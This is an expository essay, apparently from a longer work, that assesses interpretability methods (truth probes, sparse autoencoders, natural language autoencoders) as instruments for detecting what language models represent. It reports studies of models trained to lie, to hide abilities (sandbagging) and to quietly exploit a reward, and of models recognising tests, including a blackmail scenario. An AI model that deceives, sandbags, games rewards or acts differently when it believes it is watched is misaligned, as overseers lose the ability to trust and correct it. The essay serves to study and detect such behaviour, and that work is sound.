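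These tests are circular in the same way as before, because researchers can label a reply a lie only if they know that the model believes otherwise, and finding that out is already a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. A second language model that read this reasoning caught the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection had made them easier to catch. Cooney and colleagues partly avoided the circularity by checking whether the belief also affected unrelated tasks, such as the French translations. The two base models they used acted on the trained gender in 60 and 78 per cent of such cases. This is good evidence that most of the secrets were more than memorised denials, but some of the labels may still be wrong.

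*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more encouraging finding, that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. The probes' readings also depended on context. For a model trained to hide its ability at maths, the probe's result rose from 63 to 93 per cent when the conversation already contained an example of the model doing so.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

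A probe can read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 2 9B after instructing it to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. A truth probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer, only 18.1 per cent of the model's answers changed. The model may have kept other copies of the information, so the unchanged answers could still have depended on it.

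They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits each activation into simpler components called features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared in both lists, though chance would have given fewer than one. Removing 16 features from the overlap changed 12.1 per cent of the answers. Removing the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6 per cent, even though it altered the probe's reading much more. Removing 16 at random changed less than 1 per cent.

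The shared features clearly affect whether the model answers "True" or "False", but they may have little to do with lying. In one test of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and was right 40 per cent of the time. A model that reliably followed the instruction to lie would almost never have been right. Removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell further. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that what detects deception in a model can differ from what controls it.

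For some purposes this gap doesn't matter. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a probe gives useful warnings alongside other evidence. It can do this even if it detects something that only accompanies lying. The strong hope is to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with at least 95 per cent confidence. Their best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a recent open model, but the model had been prompted to lie and had not been trained to evade the probe.

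## Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need researchers to choose properties in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

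The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions, which would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few properties are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, an SAE might recover these directions, which researchers call the model's features. They also call the directions in the SAE's dictionary "features", which makes it easy to forget that the two may differ.

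### How the dictionary works

For an activation x, the SAE first computes how strongly each feature is present:

z = f(Wx + b)

W and b are numbers that the SAE learns, and f is a function that sets most of the results to zero. A common choice, TopK, keeps the k largest results and drops the rest. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each dictionary direction d by its strength in z and adding up the results, along with a constant c:

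x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK doesn't need the penalty because k already limits the number of active features.

Suppose an activation x is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If W consists of the same three directions and b and c are zero, Wx is 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5, and 5 × C is exactly (3, 4). But 3 × A + 4 × B is also (3, 4). The sparsity penalty is 5λ for C alone and 7λ for A and B together, so in an SAE with this penalty, training would favor C.

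Now suppose that A means "blue", B means "square" and C means "blue square". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn one feature for each colour and shape, six in total, while a larger one might learn the nine combinations, because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. The loss can therefore favour "blue square" even if the network keeps colour and shape separate.

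Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, each consisting of 2,304 numbers. Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so a language model usually writes a description of each one from the texts that activate it most. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and its success rate is the description's score.

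### What would count as a real feature

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature splits into simpler ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hoped SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them check claims such as "a model will never lie". Checking such a claim requires a complete list, because a missing feature might be the one involved in lying.

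An SAE could fall short of this and still be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that people often treat as one: that the dictionary recovers real structure, that a description predicts when a feature is active, that a feature is part of the computation the model uses, and that a feature helps with a practical task. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another, just as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

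### Training the same SAE again

Comparability, Regnault's test for thermometers, is easy to apply to SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a partner in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means their directions were at most about 46 degrees apart. Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of each dictionary's features had no partner in any of the other eight.

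Some of the unmatched features seemed sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Anyone who trained only the other SAE would not have found it. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An older design, which uses the sparsity penalty instead of TopK, was more consistent.

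This failure matters only if a single correct list exists. Regnault could assume that water in a bath has one temperature, but there may be several equally good ways to divide up a model's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues defend SAEs partly on these grounds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features recurred either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

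The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of the activation space, so the SAEs may have represented the same information using different directions. This defence is plausible, but the region is large, with an effective dimension around 60 per cent that of the whole space. A feature's presence in the region is therefore little evidence of what the feature represents.

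Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of many SAEs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones, much as official time relies more on consistent clocks. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling can reduce the effect of the random seed, but not a bias that every run shares, such as a preference for "blue square".

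SAEs with different dictionary sizes also learn different features. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Others made it worse because they repeated information already there, and worked only as replacements for existing features. Some of these were finer versions of one old feature, and some combined several. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries are thus more complete, but their features are less atomic, and it is hard to see how enlarging them further would produce a canonical list.

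A feature can also miss cases that it seems to cover. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts like those that activated each feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Poor texts do not explain these failures. People rated the texts blind, with real and unrelated examples mixed in. They found 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it.

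One known cause is that a general feature, such as mathematics, can fail to activate when a more specific one, such as algebra, is active. Only about 6 per cent of the well-described features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the dictionary, including features that were too rare to test. The average response rate also fell as dictionaries grew. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might therefore miss many harmful requests, even if every text that activates it is one.

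### Dead salmon and random networks

In a null control, researchers run an instrument on something that lacks the property they are looking for. Interpretability researchers learned the value of this from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random ones. They illustrated this with the function

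f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A simple saliency method explains the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by its sensitivity to each input, which is w₁ for x₁ and w₂ for x₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation. One test of saliency methods compares the maps for a network trained on images with shuffled labels with those for a properly trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on what the network had learned.

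Null controls can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. When images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation passed the test. It highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights. In ordinary photographs, a map that traces the outline of the main object may look convincing whether or not the network has learned anything.

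In the best-known null control in brain imaging, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and asking it to judge their emotions (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). A standard analysis marked parts of its brain as active. A scan contains about 130,000 small volumes, so if each has a one in a thousand chance of looking active by accident, about 130 will. The active regions disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, as Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports.

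*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a language model with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, but they consider this a very easy test to pass. Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the false positives in the salmon's brain scan. In a neural network, however, several incompatible explanations can fit the activations equally well, no matter how much data researchers collect.

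Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They randomised the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained one. When they replaced the usual representation of each word in the trained model with fresh random numbers, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the scoring could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

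Unlike the dead salmon, a random network still responds to its input. Its activations depend on the words it receives, so an SAE may find features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random networks, even features in later layers responded to only one or a few words. Studies of chess-playing models and one-layer language models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. The null control therefore counts against using description scores as evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

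Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The fully trained SAEs did only slightly better than the second version. One explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79%, and another's descriptions scored 0.90, compared with 0.88. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the constrained SAEs did as well or better.

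These figures make SAEs look worse than they are, because the constrained directions were not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can lie 37 degrees away from it, with a learned perpendicular component 0.6 times its length. With fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The strongest result came from looking for a single feature that identifies a concept, such as a programming language. One SAE with a completely random dictionary scored 0.70 on this test, the same as its trained counterpart. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

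They also tested SAEs on planted features. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. To score the reconstruction they used the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, all four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them very common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still had an FVE of about 0.67. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. How well these results carry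 over to language models depends on how much the models' features resemble independent random directions, which nobody knows.

### Testing the yardsticks

If the scores are unreliable, neither good nor bad results mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, without needing to know a language model's true features. For example, rerunning a test on the same SAE should give nearly the same score, and an SAE should generally score better as it trains. The second check resembles using a thermoscope because it needs only the order of the scores.

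Two of the tests failed badly. One takes a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on examples where every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. At some settings, scores on both tests fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. Repeating one of the tests on the same SAE gave scores with a standard deviation of 23 per cent of their average.

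Most of the other tests could separate very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and on several tests the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. The most reliable test trained simple classifiers on an SAE's features for 113 tasks, and its scores varied by only about 0.2 per cent between repeats. However, it extends the concept test on which Korznikov's random dictionary matched a trained one, so its repeatability does not show that it measures what its users want to know.

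Automated descriptions have a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random choice of examples from it, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For one kind of score on Pythia 160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent. On three of the four kinds of score, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as expected by chance. Some features may work better on some kinds of text, but that can't explain differences between two random samples of the same collection. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this variation is due to the method rather than the trait.

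Researchers often measure a feature's importance by switching it off and seeing how much the model's output changes. A feature may be active at hundreds of places in a collection of texts, and they usually test it where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this place differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that their features corresponded, and found that when two of them were compared, only 13.9 per cent of features were most active on the same word. Among features that could be measured at the same places in all six SAEs, disagreement between SAEs accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variation in measured importance when the places were chosen separately for each SAE, and for roughly none when the places were the same. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that importance was not a stable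 property of a feature, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after this result.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Practical usefulness is easier to test, because researchers can compare an SAE with whatever they would use otherwise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a language model's activations. For each task, they used practice data to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its performance on new data. They then repeated the process with probes built from SAE features added to the options. If SAEs offered something the standard methods lacked, performance should have improved.

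With plenty of good data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, since a dictionary of meaningful features should make it easier to learn from poor data. They found no overall advantage in those conditions either. SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language. The researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", recall in a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

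Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being, partly because of this result.

SAEs have also performed worse than simpler methods at controlling models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for that language and for others to the model's activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers of the model, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

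Part of the difficulty is choosing which features to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the way a feature's activity varies with a model's behaviour does not, in general, determine what changing the feature will do. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the 23rd most strongly associated feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. In tests of this kind, predictions from association were right about whether a change would raise or lower the model's output 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Predictions made by directly calculating the model's sensitivity to each feature were right 91 to 97 per cent of the time. Some disappointing results from editing features may therefore be due to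 how researchers selected the features rather than to the dictionary.

Defenders can also reply that these comparisons leave out what SAEs are best at. Training a probe for harmful intent requires labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect harmful intent. Researchers looking for an objective that someone has hidden in a model may not know what it is, so a list of candidates could be more useful to them than an accurate classifier. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can help with such exploration. This is a reasonable case for using SAEs to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. But finding nothing suspicious among an SAE's features gives little reassurance, because training another SAE might reveal features that this one missed.

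### An error that researchers could correct

One correctable source of disagreement between SAEs is that, in many language models, a few activation values are enormous for certain words. A single direction can therefore account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values distort both the reconstruction score and the ranking of features by importance.

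The effect on reconstruction is simple arithmetic. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 1 − w is about 0.0011. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33 per cent of that remainder unexplained, but this is only about 0.0004 of the total (0.0011 × 0.33), so the usual score was still 99.96 per cent.

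A feature can look very important when a researcher switches it off, even if it is only half of an arbitrary pair. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reproduce it with a strength of 10. So can a pair of features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 8⅓, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it doesn't favor the single feature, and different training runs can learn different directions. Switching off one of the pair leaves (5, 6.7), which halves the main signal and adds a large sideways error. The model's predictions get worse as a result, so the feature appears very important.

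Delisle and Tan found this in seven of the ten models they studied. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. To fix this, they subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Putting the new SAE's reconstructions into the model also did up to 44 per cent less damage to its predictions than before, which is good evidence that the change did more than make the SAEs agree.

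A penalty on the strength of features, as in the original loss, had a similar effect on agreement. In the example, the penalty is 10λ for the single feature and 16.7λ for the pair, so it favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found the older design more consistent.

Researchers are improving SAEs in a way that partly fits Chang's description of iteration. They used an imperfect instrument to find its own fault, then corrected it, as Joule and Thomson did with the air thermometer. Noël's withdrawn conclusion is also an example of self-correction. But Joule and Thomson's correction was small and further rounds would have changed little, whereas research on SAEs has not yet shown such convergence. It is closer to the work of the Royal Society's committee, which explained only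 part of the disagreement between thermometers. Even so, the committee left only a small disagreement unexplained, while SAEs still disagree on much of what they find. After Delisle and Tan's correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of all the features in a dictionary recurred in another run, about the same as before.

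## Natural language autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, someone has to work out what each direction in the dictionary means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step by turning an activation straight into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written the second.

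Such descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. A sparse autoencoder only multiplies and adds, whereas an NLA consists of two language models, which can hallucinate.

### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is prompted to describe an activation, which is inserted into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy without the later layers, receives only these passages and tries to reproduce the activation. As with a sparse autoencoder, the error is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

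Suppose the original vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Training would favour the first description, regardless of their content.

The verbaliser and reconstructor can't start as plain copies of the model, because a verbaliser that has not been trained on activations in place of words writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both parts a warm start, using guesses from Claude Opus 4.5 about what the activations contained. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict what came next, and what it "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Claude saw the text but not the activation. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's guesses from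 the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this training, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was usually 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that the guesses introduce unknown biases.

They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful outputs more likely. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. The descriptions that lead to the most accurate reconstructions earn the highest reward. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

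The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To test whether the finished NLAs encoded information in their exact wording rather than its meaning, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on what the words mean.

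### Testing descriptions by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rabbit description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the end of the first line. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

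This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't mention the answer they wanted, so it probably changed something about how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

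The most convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This check was independent of the method because the examples existed regardless of the NLA.

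These successes show that NLAs can produce good leads, but not how often, because case studies do not record how many leads went nowhere. A test on a model with a planted objective gives a better idea of the success rate.

### Readings of unspoken suspicion

Developers put a model in invented situations to test whether it will do something harmful. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect it with an NLA, but wrote that they had no ground truth because "the model's true belief is unobservable". So they checked whether the readings varied as they should if the NLA was detecting awareness, much as Cronbach and Meehl had proposed for construct validity.

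For each conversation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's responses and obtained a description of the activation at each. Another language model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the conversation as aware. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model 97 per cent of the time.

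This rule magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flags one description in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the share of conversations it wrongly flags is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At an error rate of one in a hundred, the share is almost 40 per cent. Checking 186 descriptions cannot reliably distinguish between these error rates, so the researchers needed conversations in which the model was not being tested.

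The method flagged two of 50 real conversations from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both were about designing evaluations, so the judge probably mistook the topic for a suspicion of being evaluated. Anthropic reports that the rate was below 1 per cent for ordinary use of the Claude website.

Readings were above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The method flagged 16 per cent of conversations in a test of destructive actions while coding, and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. However, the control group was small, and its result of two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The 26 per cent reading is therefore harder to dismiss than a reading just above 5 per cent, which means little on its own.

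The researchers also changed the model's activations. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a similar prompt that did not, then added or subtracted this difference. Adding it raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.

In the final experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Readings stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

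Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that these experiments don't show it is a belief. A state that represented artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would respond the same way. This objection seems right for the comparison with real conversations and for the rewritten prompts. The steering experiment has a slightly different weakness, because the added direction came from a prompt about testing and may simply have put that topic into the activations, where the NLA then found it.

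Whether this matters depends on how the readings are used. A developer who wants a more realistic test can keep rewriting it until the readings of suspicion fall, without deciding whether the model has beliefs. But to claim that a model refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, the developer would also need evidence that the suspicion affected the model's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the readings are best treated as "a relative metric". A reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time, and the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. In this respect an NLA is like a thermoscope, which shows whether temperature has risen or fallen but has no scale to measure it.

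The results of the blackmail evaluation suggest that even the order of the readings can be wrong. In this test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. The model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more conversations than the NLA flagged. One reason is that the responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss the relevant sentence. Comparing evaluations is therefore risky when their responses differ greatly in length. More worryingly, the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test either. This was one of the few places where the researchers had something close to ground truth to check the NLA against.

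Asking the model whether the conversation was a test might have prompted it to notice clues it had previously ignored, and a deceptive model might lie. Another option is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Training one requires activations for which researchers already know some of the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. A question also contains a hint, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes", whereas nobody had suggested Russian to the NLA.

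### False descriptions that still work

NLA descriptions often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, and two of the surnames end in "-ell", like the correct one.

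How often an NLA confabulates depends on the type of claim. In a July 2026 study of the method's robustness, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner found that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

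Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to identify which were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though training should gradually favour true claims if they help reconstruction more.

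Lek and colleagues found a worse trend when they trained NLAs for three smaller open models. An index that combined unsupported claims with faults in the writing rose along with the FVE. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.96, but any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures do not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative, since another language model that read only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

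False descriptions can still be very informative. Suppose an NLA has to describe only three activations, from texts about dogs, baking and football.

| Topic of the text | Description by NLA A | Description by NLA B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | "About dogs" | "About baking" |
| Baking | "About baking" | "About football" |
| Football | "About football" | "About dogs" |

If B's reconstructor has learned to turn "About baking" into the activation for dogs, both NLAs have an FVE of 1, but every description from B is false. Translating B's descriptions into French would not reveal this, because they would still be about the wrong topics. Similarly, comparing air thermometers with each other could not reveal that someone had replaced every reading t with t²/100. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes in style push an NLA towards using words with their normal meanings.

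Zhang and Turner tried to produce something like B in a real NLA. They used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and asked Claude to write false statements for the warm start. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning and compared the result with an NLA that started from Claude's honest guesses. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is true of the model's computation.

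| | Honest warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false explanations reconstructed activations almost as well as the one that started from honest explanations, even though 99.3 per cent of its final claims were implausible. The second NLA's claims also became less plausible during training as its FVE rose.

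Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, as in B. An experiment on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gives this some support. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for changing the topics and style. About 90 per cent of the original details were false, but replacing the few true ones may have caused much of the drop, so both explanations could be partly right.

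Reinforcement learning did remove some false statements. In another version, Zhang and Turner ended all of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 of the roughly 780 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Training thus removes statements that are useless for reconstruction, whether or not they are false.

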